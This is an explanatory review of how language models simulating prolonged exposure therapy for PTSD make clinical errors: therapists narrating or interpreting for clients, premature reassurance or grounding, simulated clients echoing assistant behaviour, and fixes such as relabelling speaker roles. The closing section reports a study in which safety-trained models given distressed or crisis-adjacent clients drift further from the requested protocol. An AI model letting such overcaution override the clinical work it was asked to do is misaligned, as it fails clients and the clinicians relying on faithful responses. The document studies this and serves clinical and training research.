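# Subtle Clinical Errors in AI-Simulated Therapy: Role Drift, Premature Processing and Misapplied Distress Ratings

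## How a prolonged exposure session works and how models simulate one

Prolonged exposure (PE) is a manual-based psychotherapy for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). The client repeatedly revisits the memory of a trauma, along with the places and situations that recall it, until they become much less frightening. Researchers now use large language models to write imitation PE sessions, partly because real transcripts are private, scarce and expensive to annotate, and partly because trainee therapists need material to practise on. The imitations read smoothly, but a clinician can find mistakes in them that a lay reader would miss. BN, Mattioli and colleagues (2025) named three of these in *How Real Are Synthetic Therapy Conversations?* Role drift means that one speaker takes over work that belongs to the other. Premature processing means that the therapist reflects, interprets or intervenes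 while the client should still be reliving the memory. A misapplied distress rating is a number that the therapist requests, times or uses in a way that defeats its clinical purpose. Each mistake breaks a particular rule of the treatment.

### Inside a session

PE is based on the idea that PTSD persists because of avoidance. Avoiding a memory brings short-term relief but keeps the client from learning that the memory is harmless and that the distress would have passed. PE therapists therefore use two forms of exposure. During in vivo exposure, the client enters safe situations they have been avoiding. During imaginal exposure, the client retells the trauma aloud in the present tense, usually with eyes closed.

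*Prolonged Exposure Consultant Training Program Supplemental Materials* (Sherrill, Zwiebach and colleagues, 2020) lays out the order of treatment in checklists and rating forms that Emory University clinicians derived from the PE manual by Edna Foa and colleagues. A course takes eight to twelve 90-minute sessions. The first two prepare the client with an overview of the treatment, an interview about the trauma, slow breathing, and a list of ten to fifteen situations the client avoids. Imaginal exposure begins in the third session and continues in every session after that.

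A typical middle session opens with symptom questionnaires and a review of homework. Rothbaum, in *Intermediate Sessions*, allows about ten minutes for the homework, three for the agenda and 40 to 45 for the imaginal exposure. Before the first retelling, the therapist also has to explain the reason for deliberately revisiting the memory. According to PE, flashbacks and constant watchfulness are signs that the memory is "unfinished business", and therapists often explain this with an analogy such as a bad meal or a file cabinet. The therapist then asks the client to close their eyes, picture the event as vividly as possible, and describe it, including thoughts and feelings, as if it were happening now. This continues for roughly 30 to 45 minutes. A client who finishes the story sooner starts again, so one session can contain several retellings.

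During the retelling, the therapist asks the client to rate their current distress from 0 to 100 on the Subjective Units of Distress Scale (SUDS). The therapist introduces the scale in the second session and asks for anchor points, experiences from the client's own life that stand for 0, 50, 75 and 100, so a 75 refers to something specific in that client's history. In imaginal exposure, the therapist asks for a rating about every five minutes, and under Emory's standard, a request is on time if it comes within 30 seconds of the five-minute mark. The client should answer quickly, without leaving the image. Afterwards, the therapist and client discuss whether the distress fell over the session and, if it did not, what that means.

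The Center for Deployment Psychology's *FAQs for Prolonged Exposure (PE)* includes a question from a therapist who worries that asking for distress ratings distracts the patient, and who thinks the patient's face and voice already show the distress.

Apart from these requests, the therapist says little. A few brief comments encourage the client to stay with the memory, return to the present tense, or describe a thought, emotion or bodily sensation they are skipping. Sherrill and colleagues want trainees to start the exposure quickly and then "get out of the patient's way". The therapist keeps track of details worth revisiting and saves discussion of the memory for later.

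During the exposure, a client is welcome to report thoughts he had during the event, such as thinking at the moment of impact that he was about to die. Commentary on the event, such as why it happened or what kind of person it has made him, has to wait until after the exposure. The Emory trainers call this commentary editorialising, and they expect the therapist to limit it and to avoid questions that promote it.

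From about the fifth session, the client retells only the hotspots, the most distressing moments in the memory. The therapist explains why the focus changes and helps the client identify these moments. Emory advises trainees who are unsure when to switch to do so after two sessions on the full memory. In the final session, the client returns to the whole memory for a shorter exposure of 15 to 20 minutes.

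Processing begins when the client opens their eyes after the retelling. The client and therapist discuss what the retelling brought up, and the therapist is meant to follow more than lead. Psychotherapy Academy's *Processing Imaginal Exposure for PTSD* suggests beginning with "You did great. How was that for you?" and hearing the client's observations before offering any.

A sample transcript in the Emory materials shows how processing depends on the exposure before it. The patient is a soldier who shot a child combatant. He has just finished the retelling, rates his distress at about 60, and says the boy's demeanour stood out today. The therapist asks him to show how the boy held the gun, then returns to other details from the retelling, including his hesitation before he fired and his first thought after the shot, which was whether his own men were still safe. The therapist asks twice what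 this says about him, and the patient reaches "I did my job" by himself. The therapist offered only details that the patient had supplied, and he could supply them because he had stayed in the memory long enough. Suggesting the same conclusion twenty minutes earlier would have interrupted the retelling that produced those details.

### The fidelity checklist

Fidelity is how far a session follows the treatment it claims to deliver. BN and colleagues adopted a checklist of eleven items, to each of which a rater answers yes, no or not applicable. In condensed form:

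| Stage | What the therapist should do |
|---|---|
| Before the exposure | Explain the rationale; give the instructions; introduce hotspots and the reason for them; help the client identify hotspots; orient the client to the exposure planned for that session |
| During the exposure | Monitor SUDS about every five minutes; use appropriate reinforcing comments; elicit thoughts and feelings as appropriate; prompt for present tense and closed eyes; keep the exposure going for about 30 to 45 minutes (about 15 in the final one) |
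| After the exposure | Process the experience with the client |

These items match ones that Sherrill and colleagues spread over separate rating forms for the third, fourth, middle and final sessions, so no single session should get a "yes" on all eleven. For example, a client doing imaginal exposure for the first time has no hotspots to identify yet, and a rater who marked that item "no" would be faulting a correct session.

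On Emory's own forms, unlike the eleven-item list, the rater also grades the adequacy of the therapist's work from 1 to 5 and notes whether the therapist used interventions from outside the manual. The eleven items also don't cover order or who did the talking, so a therapist who interprets the memory halfway through the retelling and again at the end still gets a yes on the processing item.

### One writer, two models, or a model and a person

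The simplest way to simulate a session is to have one model write the whole script. The prompt describes a client, a therapist and a stage of therapy, and the model writes both speakers' lines in one pass. Neither character has private knowledge. The same model generates the client's memory and the therapist's response to it, with only the speaker labels separating the two roles.

Researchers can also have two models talk to each other, with one instructed to play the therapist and the other the client. Qiu and Lan generated counselling dialogues this way in 2024, and BN and colleagues cite their work as a forerunner. In this setup, the therapist model has to elicit any client details missing from its instructions. But each model's replies become part of the other's input, so an error by one can lead to errors by the other.

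In the remaining arrangement, a person takes one of the roles. Stanford HAI's *To Practice PTSD Treatment, Therapists Are Using AI Patients* (2025) describes TherapyTrainer, an app in which a practising therapist holds five mock sessions with a simulated client played by a language model. The Stanford team wrote two clients, a combat veteran in his thirties and a middle-aged woman with a history of sexual trauma and partner violence. A second AI role, the consultant, comments on the therapist's technique. The app teaches written exposure therapy, a relative of PE in which patients write about the trauma under a therapist's guidance. Because a human plays the therapist, the human is responsible for keeping to the protocol, and a model can make errors only as the client or the consultant.

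These differences limit how far a finding generalizes. The examples behind the three error labels all come from scripts that a single model wrote without a separate conversation partner, so the errors are mistakes in writing the dialogue and can't be the result of a partner misleading the model.

### Thousand Voices of Trauma

The scripts come from a public dataset described in *Thousand Voices of Trauma* (BN, Sherrill and colleagues, 2025) and built from 500 fictional cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, wrote six dialogues for each case, 3,000 in all.

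A program generated the cases by choosing each client's age (18 to 80), gender, ethnicity, occupation and living situation, then checking the combination for logical consistency. It then added a co-occurring condition, such as depression or chronic pain, to most cases, and between one and three trauma-related behaviours, such as nightmares or self-blame. It gave the therapist an age and a gender. The program chose the type of trauma and the session topic independently, so some pairings are odd. The paper gives the example of a natural disaster paired with a session about workplace trauma, and defends such pairings on the ground that real clients also bring several sources of stress to therapy.

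The six dialogues cover orientation to the exposure, the imaginal exposure itself, SUDS monitoring, reinforcing comments, the eliciting of thoughts and feelings, and processing. The prompts suggest that the dialogues are only loosely connected. Each has its own prompt, and the template has a slot for the case profile but not for the text of the other dialogues, so the model wrote the distress ratings without access to the retelling they should accompany. In a real session, the ratings, encouragement and retelling happen together. In their NeurIPS slides, BN and colleagues call the dialogues "conversational perspectives". The dialogues are probably better described that way, as separate sketches of the same client at different points in a treatment hour, than as one continuous session.

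The prompts also specify very short therapist lines and long client ones, with natural pauses and, in most cases, filler words. The prompt for the full exposure calls for a dialogue that realistically represents 30 to 45 minutes. But the model doesn't write the script in real time, so it can only write as though five minutes had gone by.

More troubling, some prompts include instructions that a PE supervisor would question. The prompt on thoughts and feelings has the therapist elicit them "during and after" the exposure and connect them to the client's "broader trauma experience and recovery journey". Making that connection is processing work. The prompt for the exposure itself lists grounding techniques as an example of supportive intervention, although grounding turns attention from the memory to the room. Licensed psychotherapists with PE experience helped refine these prompts, so the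 wording isn't simply an oversight by engineers. Where Claude followed a prompt and the result broke protocol, the prompt is partly at fault. Nobody has yet separated the prompts' effect from the model's own tendencies.

Other models might have done worse than Claude. In the dataset paper, BN and colleagues print orientation dialogues that five models wrote for the same client and therapist, and judge Claude's the most faithful to the structure of PE. The dialogue was only supposed to explain the coming exposure, but Llama 4, a model from Meta, went straight on into the exposure, and after a few lines its therapist proposed to "process this for a moment". One sample proves little about Llama 4, but it makes the problem less likely to be peculiar to Claude. Seven therapists rated two of the finished transcripts, and their reviews were mixed.

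### Where the three labels come from

The dataset's five authors and Dominik Mattioli made the comparison that produced the labels. BN and colleagues compared 200 of the synthetic conversations with 200 real ones. The real sessions lasted between an hour and an hour and a half. Amazon's HealthScribe transcribed them, people checked the transcripts, and the researchers removed pauses, laughter and other non-verbal cues from both sets. Most of the paper is statistical. The researchers broadly found that turn-taking in the two sets matched closely, but several measures of treatment content did not.

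Each "conversation" in the dataset is one segment, and the paper does not state whether the six segments of a case were joined before they were compared with full sessions. The sample size is also unclear. The paper uses the Mann-Whitney test, whose statistic cannot exceed the product of the two group sizes. With 200 in each group, the maximum would be 40,000, but the largest values in the paper are 2,500, which fits groups of 50.

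The error labels come from an exercise separate from these tests, in which annotators with clinical training or supervision read synthetic dialogues and marked exchanges that followed or broke PE guidelines. One licensed psychotherapist then reviewed the annotations. The paper includes five exchanges as illustrations.

In an earlier preprint, BN and colleagues found something wrong with all five examples. The version published in November 2025 describes them quite differently, though it keeps the figure caption, which mentions role drift in the first example and premature reflection in the fourth.

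| Example | Preprint | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Role drift: the therapist takes over the client's job of telling the story | Role drift: the therapist reflects on a remark instead of steering the client back to the memory |
| 2 | Lost focus on the exposure target, which lets the client avoid it | Generic affirmation: an overused phrase that does not fit this client |
| 3 | Premature reflection or intervention by the therapist | No error: the client is immersed in the memory, as intended |
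| 4 | Premature reflection or intervention by the therapist | Premature reflection by the client, who starts analysing during the exposure |
| 5 | Improper use of SUDS | No error: the therapist brings the client back to the trauma scene |

On the later reading, the examples contain two clear lapses, one weak phrase and two exchanges a supervisor would approve of. The distress-rating (SUDS) error no longer appears in them, although the published discussion still lists improper SUDS implementation among the violations shown in the figure. The only description of this error is a sentence in the preprint, according to which the exchange keeps the dialogue flowing but compromises the validity of the assessment. It is therefore the worst documented of the three errors, at least in this paper.

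The revision kept the term "role drift" but changed its meaning. A therapist who narrates the client's memory has clearly taken over the client's job, whereas one who reflects on a remark in the middle of an exposure is doing a therapist's job at the wrong time, which most clinicians would probably call premature processing. The revision also reassigned the fourth example from the therapist to the client. These changes show that one team could interpret its own material in two ways within a year. The categories are still useful, since the preprint's definitions are clear enough to work with.

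A second, independent rater is the usual protection against that, but BN and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure agreement between raters. They say the annotations are meant to illustrate typical lapses and are not "quantitative ground truth". They do not report how many dialogues the annotators read or how many contained an error, so readers cannot calculate an error rate. They also present the checklist in a table but report no checklist scores for either set of conversations.

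The missing comparison with real sessions is harder to excuse. The annotators reviewed synthetic dialogues, and the paper does not count the same errors in the 200 real ones. Human therapists make them too. The pitfalls that Sherrill and colleagues list for trainees include reassuring the patient too much during the exposure, asking questions that invite the patient to editorialise, and suggesting elements of the memory to the patient. If the therapists in the real recordings made these errors as often as the scripted ones, the errors would still matter for anyone who trains on the scripts, but they would not distinguish synthetic sessions from real ones.

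The model's age also matters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote every synthetic dialogue in the study, and BN and colleagues leave the comparison with other models to future work.

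## Role drift: when therapist and client stop doing their own jobs

BN and colleagues first used the term role drift for a therapist who tells the client's story for her. A therapist can also supply the client's feelings or conclusions. Simulated clients drift too, becoming articulate, agreeable and full of suggestions, much like the AI assistants that play them. Nearly all measurements of role drift so far concern the client.

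### When the therapist supplies the memory

The theory behind PE explains why the therapist can't do the client's part of the work. In her account of the treatment in *Psychotherapies for PTSD*, Edna Foa traces PTSD to the mistaken beliefs that the world is extremely dangerous and that "I am extremely incompetent". A client who gets through the memory in her own words gains some evidence against both beliefs, but if the therapist tells the story for her, she learns mainly that the therapist can bear to tell it.

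At Emory, Sherrill and colleagues tell trainees to use almost nothing but open-ended prompts, because the therapist doesn't know what happened and patients "can be very suggestible". When patients can't recall something, the therapist asks what they do remember and gives them time. If the detail still doesn't come, therapist and patient discuss the gap during processing, as something to understand and accept. Patients also skip details they remember but find too painful, and the therapist then asks "what else?" or "what haven't you told me?"

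In the invented example below, the client was driving when a van hit her car. The first two rows come from the imaginal exposure and the last from the processing afterwards.

| The client's words | A therapist who takes over | A therapist who leaves the work to her |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm at the junction. The van's coming from the left." | "You slam on the brakes, but there's no time." | "What happens next?" |
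| "It hits us. It's so loud." | "You're terrified you're going to die." | "What are you feeling?" |
| "I keep going back to the second before." | "There was nothing you could have done." | "You said you were looking at the radio. Tell me about that." |

With the therapist in the middle column, the client can get through the session by saying yes. When the other therapist asks what happens next, she says she isn't braking because she is looking down at the radio. When asked what she feels, she says she is annoyed with her brother for changing the station. No therapist could have guessed either detail, and the radio may well be why she blames herself. The therapist who suggested she was braking has obscured the radio's role, and he reassures her about a version of the crash she doesn't remember.

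His reassurance also comes after the exposure has ended, when it is permitted, so it isn't premature processing. It is still role drift, because he has reached her conclusion for her. The Emory trainers let therapists form hypotheses about what the patient might come to see, and they ask trainees who are lost to prepare at least two. The problem arises when the therapist puts the hypothesis into the question. Asking a soldier "Can you consider the idea that you were just doing your job?" gives him the answer, and he is likely to reject it. Saying "You mentioned something about rules of engagement" brings him back to his own words. According to Sherrill and colleagues, patients also remember their own thoughts better than anything the therapist told them.

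The therapist can still offer observations and help the client make sense of her reactions. Psychotherapy Academy allows the therapist to remark that a patient cried less today, and to help her understand her reactions during and after the trauma, provided he doesn't tell her how she should feel or think. A rater could therefore check whether the therapist's statement is based on something he saw in the session or heard from the client. If it is, he is probably within his role.

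This error is also harder to see when a single model writes the whole script, because the model can make the therapist's guess turn out right every time. A trainee who reads many such scripts, or a model trained on them, could easily learn that guessing is harmless.

Nobody has counted how often simulated PE therapists do this. The nearest evidence comes from general counselling. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), experts commented on Japanese-language sessions in which AI models played both parts. They found the counsellors too directive, too quick to give advice, and weak at reflecting emotions and unexpressed meaning. One counsellor built on Claude sometimes dominated the exchange with long responses, and one built on GPT moved quickly to problem solving. The experts' comments weren't counted, and the sessions weren't trauma treatment,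 but the experts described a similar habit of doing the client's thinking.

### When the client sounds like an assistant

The same experts thought the simulated clients were overly compliant. The clients showed little resistance, ambivalence or negative emotion, and often accepted suggestions without qualification. This is unrealistic, and in PE it also limits what trainees can practice, because a trainee whose client never avoids anything has no reason to ask "what else?"

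*PatientAct* (Sabour, NG and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of simulating a client, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers wrote 40 cases of depression and anxiety, and each simulated client spoke for 15 turns with the same therapist model. They barred the therapist from teaching techniques or pushing for a resolution, so a client who started solving problems did so with little prompting.

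One case concerned an elderly woman with depression after criticism at work and conflict with her partner. Under an earlier simulator, Patient-ψ, she described her life at home as "walking on eggshells" by the fourth turn. By the seventh she was proposing to speak up about something small, and near the end she felt "a little lighter". Under a second simulator, AnnaAgent, she expressed plenty of emotion but never pushed back. Under a third, ConsistentMI, she ran out of things to say and finished with repeated thanks and goodbyes.

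The ratings are better evidence than one case. Three annotators with backgrounds in psychology rated each of 80 conversations from 1 to 5, without knowing which simulator had produced it. For the quality of the client's resistance, the three earlier simulators averaged between 3.02 and 3.15, where a 3 means that resistance is present but formulaic. PatientAct, the researchers' own system, averaged 3.82. It also scored higher on the pace of disclosure, averaging 4.15 against 3.05 to 3.65 for the earlier simulators.

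PatientAct controls what information the client model can see. Each item in the client's history becomes available only when trust reaches a set threshold. Trust runs from 1 to 4, starts at 2.5 and changes by a quarter or half point in response to the therapist's behaviour. Early on, the client can mention trouble getting out of bed, but can't discuss a childhood rejection until trust is high. If the therapist asks about the rejection too soon, the client may go silent, change the subject or argue.

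When Sabour and colleagues then removed the trust thresholds from the system, the rating for disclosure fell from 4.15 to 3.22. When they put the whole profile in the prompt from the start, the rating for resistance fell from 3.82 to 2.78. Some of the over-openness therefore comes from how researchers set up the client, which they can change without training a new model.

How well this would apply to PE is unclear, and Sabour and colleagues warn that PTSD may involve different dynamics. A PE client can trust the therapist completely and still skip the worst moment of the memory because it is painful. A simulator for PE would probably need a threshold for pain as well as for trust.

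Raters also have to be careful not to count every insight as drift. In PE, the client should reach conclusions, as the soldier in Emory's transcript did, but only after the retelling and the questions that follow it. A client who arrives with a finished explanation of her difficulties, or who starts advising the therapist, has skipped the work the session is for.

#### Comparisons with human role-players

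Counselling students have long practised on each other, so researchers can compare simulated clients with human role-players. In *Comparing Human Role-Players and LLM-Simulated Clients in Online Counselling Training*, Rudolph, Steigerwald and Albrecht (2026) analysed 64 German-language chats in which a fellow student played the client and 74 in which Mistral's open-weight model Mixtral 8x7B did. Both sets used the same case studies. A trained classifier then sorted the sentences by their function in the conversation.

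| Share of the speaker's sentences | Human client | Simulated client |
|---|---|---|
| Client: clarifying the problem | 59.07% | 45.47% |
| Client: help and problem solving | 10.67% | 17.63% |
| Client: closing formalities | 5.95% | 11.95% |
| Counsellor: reflecting facts | 26.07% | 36.37% |
| Counsellor: steering the conversation | 23.20% | 12.17% |

The researchers conclude that simulated clients disclosed the problems in their prompt more readily and moved to solutions sooner, in a more ordered conversation with clear openings and closings. The shares alone don't prove that disclosure was faster, because the simulated clients' extra problem solving and goodbyes add up to 13 percentage points, which accounts for nearly all of the gap in clarification. The analysis over time provides better support. Human clients kept returning to the problem, while simulated clients disclosed it early and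 turned to solutions and resources in the second half.

The counsellors also behaved differently with simulated clients, using about half as large a share of their sentences to steer the conversation. That is a worry for training, since a client who tells her story in good order gives the trainee little need to steer. But some of the steering in the human chats was practical, such as agreeing to take turns writing, and the two sets of chats ran on different platforms. The human clients were also students playing a part, and real clients may well be less orderly.

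*Evaluating Role-Consistency in LLMs for Counselor Training* (Rudolph, Engert and Albrecht, 2026) presents 164 test cases for the group's virtual client, VirCo. Each case consists of a conversation so far and a new message from the counsellor that the model must answer in character. In 65 cases, the counsellor asks about the client's life, including facts that the persona description leaves out. Another 45 repeat or build on earlier questions. The remaining 54 contain messages a counsellor shouldn't or normally wouldn't send: a question about the longest river in the world, a suggestion to lock up a son until he tells the truth, rudeness, or text full of noise.

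GPT-4 and human raters judged whether the client's replies fitted the conversation by their coherence, accurate content and natural flow. Raters can use these criteria to detect a client who drops the character altogether. But a client who remains a worried mother in every detail would pass on all three, even if she agreed with whatever the counsellor proposed and offered a sensible plan for talking to her son. Raters also can't tell from single replies whether a persona is gradually lost over many turns.

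### Echoing between two models

When two models talk to each other, a client can go further and take over the partner's role. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) named this failure in *Echoing*. In one of their examples, a model that is supposed to book a hotel room for a customer starts talking like the hotel. In more than 2,500 conversations, mostly about buying and selling, echoing rates ranged from 5% to 70% depending on the model and setting. Models playing customers echoed more than those playing sellers, possibly because training data favours the voice of the business.

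Echoing was less common in medical consultations between a model doctor and a model patient. It appeared only in some models, affecting 2% of conversations with GPT-5, 15% to 18% with Gemini 2.5 models and 30% with the small Llama 3.1 8B. Shekkizhar and colleagues suspect that a doctor's clear authority helps to keep the roles apart. Therapists have some of that authority, but a PE therapist is supposed to hold back and let the client lead the processing, so the two settings are only partly comparable.

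Reasoning and role instructions reduced echoing slightly. Models that reasoned before answering echoed in 32.8% of conversations, compared with 37.7% for those that didn't, and more reasoning didn't lower the rate further. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the worst performer, still echoed in more than 60% of conversations when instructed to represent only the customer's interests. Making each model declare its role with every reply lowered the rate to about 9%, but that test covered GPT and Claude Sonnet models and left out Gemini, so the result isn't directly comparable with the overall rates.

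#### Giving each model its own view of the conversation

In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) tried changing how each model receives the conversation. SPASM generates large numbers of dialogues between a client with a problem and a responder. It builds each client from attributes such as age, occupation, emotional state and willingness to disclose. One model rejects implausible combinations, another turns the attributes into a description, and a third detects when the conversation has reached a natural end. The topics include emotional support, legal trouble and money.

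A chat model normally receives a conversation with each line marked "user" or "assistant", and it is trained to write the assistant's next line. This works when the other speaker is a person. When two models talk to each other, each needs its own lines marked "assistant" and the other's marked "user", so a single transcript with fixed labels can't be right for both.

SPASM stores who spoke without deciding who is the user or assistant, then makes a separate copy for each model. For an invented three-turn dialogue, the copies look like this:

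| Stored speaker | Words | Client's copy | Responder's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responder (R) | "What's on your mind?" | partner | self |
| Client (C) | "I haven't driven since the crash." | self | partner |
| Responder (R) | "What happens when you try?" | partner | self |

In symbols, the stored history after *t* turns is *H*ₜ = ((*s*₁, *c*₁), …, (*s*ₜ, *c*ₜ)), where *s* is the speaker and *c* the words. For model *i*, a function φᵢ replaces the name of each speaker:

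φᵢ(*s*) = self if *s* = *i*, and partner if *s* ≠ *i*

The model then receives Ψᵢ(*H*ₜ) = ((φᵢ(*s*₁), *c*₁), …, (φᵢ(*s*ₜ), *c*ₜ)). Here the stored history is ((R, *c*₁), (C, *c*₂), (R, *c*₃)), and the client's copy is ((partner, *c*₁), (self, *c*₂), (partner, *c*₃)). The words and their order stay the same. The client model uses that copy to write the fourth line.

Now suppose both models shared one transcript that marked the responder as the assistant. When the client model came to write the fourth line, its input would contain an assistant who asks helpful questions and a user who can't drive. Its training would make it more likely to write as the helpful speaker, and it might produce, "Have you thought about starting with short trips?" Luo and Laban report a similar real case. A client who felt overwhelmed by financial planning asked the responder, in only its second line, "Have you thought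 about creating a budget first?" Later the client added "I'm here for you", and the responder thanked it.

#### What the relabelling achieved

Luo and Laban tested three models in all nine pairings and kept everything but the form of the history the same. With ordinary concatenation, in which the models received a standard labelled transcript, human raters found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations:

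| Client model | With GPT-4o-mini as responder | With DeepSeek-V3.2 as responder | With Qwen-Plus as responder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82% | 63% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12% | 41% | 24% |
| Qwen-Plus | 9% | 33% | 19% |

After the relabelling, the human rate was 0% for every pairing. The raters read 50 conversations per pairing from the ordinary condition, so small differences within the table mean little, but a fall from 82% to 0% is far more than chance would explain. Both raters labelled a sample of 200 conversations and agreed on 92% of them.

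It is unclear whether people checked every conversation behind these zeros. Luo and Laban write in their description of the method that people read every relabelled conversation, but in the caption to their results they write that people checked only those a model judge had flagged. The judge flagged between 3% and 24% of the conversations, and the raters overruled it each time. The zeros are solid if the raters read everything, but if they read only the flagged conversations, the count would leave out any echoing the judge missed.

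Luo and Laban hypothesize three causes of echoing. First, ambiguous labels lead a model to treat its partner's lines as the pattern it should continue. Second, developers train models as assistants, rewarding them for cooperating, explaining and making suggestions. They rarely train models to be a person who asks for help and argues with it, so a model playing a client tends to slip back into acting as an assistant. Third, the two models reinforce each other's behavior. Once a client has given advice, the advice stays in the history, the partner responds to it, and both models keep to the new arrangement.

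The experiment supports the first hypothesis most directly, because only the labels changed. But it doesn't rule out the other two, since clearer labels might also remove the cues that trigger the assistant's habits and might keep one slip from leading to more. Ambiguous labels also can't be the whole explanation. With the same kind of transcript and GPT-4o-mini as the responder, the rate was 82% when the client was also GPT-4o-mini and 9% when it was Qwen-Plus. That difference must come from the models themselves, most likely from their training.

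The earlier study by Shekkizhar and colleagues is another reason for caution. Each model kept its own version of the conversation, which probably already identified the lines it had written, yet some models still echoed in most conversations. The study used different tasks and models, so it doesn't contradict SPASM's result, but it makes a fix that works in every case unlikely.

The biggest obstacle to applying SPASM to therapy is its responder, which Luo and Laban instructed to talk like a casual peer, avoid structured advice and not act "overly supportive or therapeutic". No one has yet shown that the relabelling works when the partner is a therapist whose questions and reflections fill the history. SPASM also capped conversations at 25 turns per speaker, while a PE session lasts 90 minutes.

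Echoing is also the wrong measure for the therapist in the car-crash example. A message counts as echoing if it is more typical of the partner's role than of the speaker's own. "You slam on the brakes, but there's no time" addresses the client in a therapist's voice, so a rater looking for echoing would have no reason to mark it. There is also nothing in that line for relabelling to correct, and relabelling can't be applied at all to the single-model *Thousand Voices* scripts.

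## Premature processing: interpreting or calming before the exposure is finished

A therapist who leaves the story, the feelings and the conclusions to the client can still err by responding to them too soon. Premature processing can be an interpretation, a comforting word, a breathing exercise or a piece of advice. Most of these are good practice in ordinary counselling, and some would be good practice half an hour later in the same PE session.

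### What a therapist can say during the exposure

Rothbaum, in *Safety Behaviors and In Vivo Exposure*, advises therapists to tell the patient beforehand that the exposure isn't a conversation and that the therapist will say little until it is over. When asking for a distress rating, the therapist might add "You're doing great. What's happening now?" to return the patient to the story. If the patient is crying hard, the therapist can occasionally say "Stay with it."

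How much the therapist talks also depends on the client. In the Center for Deployment Psychology's demonstration video *Prolonged Exposure Session 3*, the client engages well from the start, so the therapist says little, and processing follows a break. In the Center's *PE Session 5*, the client is numb, so the therapist prompts him more, pointing him to details, emotions and thoughts in the memory. A rater looking for premature processing should therefore check whether a comment leads the client further into the memory or out of it, because counting the therapist's words can't identify the error.

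The therapist saves interpretation for processing, and often leaves guilt and blame until later still. Rothbaum usually waits a few sessions before addressing them, and if a patient raises them early, she acknowledges the issue and promises to come back to it. She explains that patients often change their minds simply by going over the memory, whereas a therapist who starts too early ends up trying to talk them out of a belief. One woman had blamed herself for decades for a gang rape in her teens. Midway through treatment, after many retellings, she remarked, "There were four of them. There was one of me."

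Rothbaum makes an exception for survivors of childhood sexual abuse. She often tells them early in treatment that a child can't consent, so that they needn't worry about her reaction to their story. PE therapists can share their opinions, but not in the middle of a retelling.

### "That's a really powerful insight"

Suppose the client from the car-crash example is back at the junction, with the van approaching. "I'm looking at the radio," she says. "I think that's why I can't forgive myself. I always have to be in control." The therapist replies, "That's a really powerful insight." In their 2025 comparison, BN and colleagues use this remark to illustrate how a therapist can sound empathic while breaking protocol.

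The reply sounds kind because it shows that he was listening and gives her the credit. It doesn't advise or contradict her, and a supervisor in another kind of therapy might well approve of it.

But the van hasn't hit the car yet. Her first sentence is in the scene, and the other two are comments on it from years later. They may be true, but they are easier to say than what comes next. By praising them, the therapist rewards her for leaving the memory, and her natural response is to thank him or explain the insight further instead of returning to the crash. He has also endorsed an explanation before hearing the evidence. If she had continued, she might have remembered that her brother had just changed the station and that she looked down for a second, which has little to do with a need for control.

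A PE therapist would more likely say, "You're looking at the radio. What's happening now?" He would note the remark about control and return to it once her eyes were open. Waiting does no harm, and by then she may no longer believe what she said.

The client in this example started reflecting before the therapist did. A rater should mark the therapist's reply separately, because it determines whether the client spends one sentence or ten minutes away from the exposure. BN and colleagues may have encouraged such replies by asking for "empathetic and insightful responses" in the scripts' prompt on thoughts and feelings.

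### Reflection, reassurance, grounding and problem-solving

Reflection is only one way to interrupt. Continuing the invented example, a therapist could also do any of the following while the van is still approaching:

| Kind of interruption | What the therapist says | Where it would belong |
|---|---|---|
| Early reflection | "That's a really powerful insight." | In processing, after the client's own observations |
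| Early reassurance | "It's over. Nothing can hurt you now." | Before the exposure, when explaining that memories aren't dangerous |
| Early grounding | "Feel your feet on the floor and take a slow breath." | With a client who has lost touch with the room |
| Early problem-solving | "Let's work out how you could start driving again." | In planning the homework |

Reassurance is the hardest of these to judge. Rothbaum's list of suitable comments includes "Stay with the image. You're safe here." The first sentence keeps the client in the memory, and the second makes it easier to stay there. But "You're safe here" followed by "open your eyes" would end the exposure. A rater who searched transcripts for the word "safe" would flag both comments, though only the second is an error.

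Grounding is meant to lower distress, but it nearly always takes the client out of the memory. It may also become a safety behaviour. Rothbaum warns about these small precautions, which make a feared situation bearable and let people believe that the precautions kept them safe. One veteran went shopping as his exposure homework, but his anxiety didn't fall. He turned out to be checking every aisle before his wife walked down it. Rothbaum is writing about in vivo exposure, but a breathing exercise in the middle of a retelling could work the same way if the client concludes that she coped only because of the breathing.

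PE teaches slow breathing for patients to practise between sessions. But Kognito, a company that makes training simulations for health professionals, advises therapists that patients rarely need it, even after imaginal exposure. Calming them this way may reinforce the belief that anxiety is dangerous.

Premature calming appeared in AI-simulated therapy before anyone measured it. In the sample dialogues that BN and colleagues published with their dataset, Llama 4's therapist says "You're safe now. Stay with me. Breathe" a few lines into the retelling. Llama 3.1 70B's therapist promises deep breathing and muscle relaxation, then begins by asking the client to imagine a safe, relaxing place. The therapists who reviewed the finished Claude transcripts wanted fewer repetitive interventions, such as "take a deep breath".

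### Four models in the therapist's chair

*AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (BN, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) tested how newer models respond when a client is in the middle of PE. All five authors also worked on the *Thousand Voices* dataset and the 2025 comparison, so this is a follow-up, not an independent replication. The test material also came from their own dataset.

They took 250 therapy turns from the dataset and had Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.5 122B, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-OSS-20B each write the therapist's next reply. GPT-5.4 sorted the turns by severity into 12 routine, 57 distressed, 175 crisis-adjacent and 6 at imminent risk. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 then each scored every reply on six criteria, with a protocol-following reply for comparison. This produced about 3,000 sets of scores.

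Acknowledgment, meaning that the reply recognises the client's distress, was almost perfect. Three models averaged at least 0.99 out of 1 and GPT-OSS-20B averaged 0.91. The scores for therapeutic appropriateness and protocol fidelity were much lower. In each cell below, appropriateness comes first and fidelity second:

| Model | Routine | Distress | Crisis-adjacent | Imminent risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
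| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.94 / 0.78 | 0.95 / 0.64 | 0.90 / 0.57 | 0.72 / 0.11 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.78 / 0.53 | 0.80 / 0.53 | 0.61 / 0.36 | 0.33 / 0.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.83 / 0.75 | 0.80 / 0.58 | 0.62 / 0.34 | 0.33 / 0.00 |
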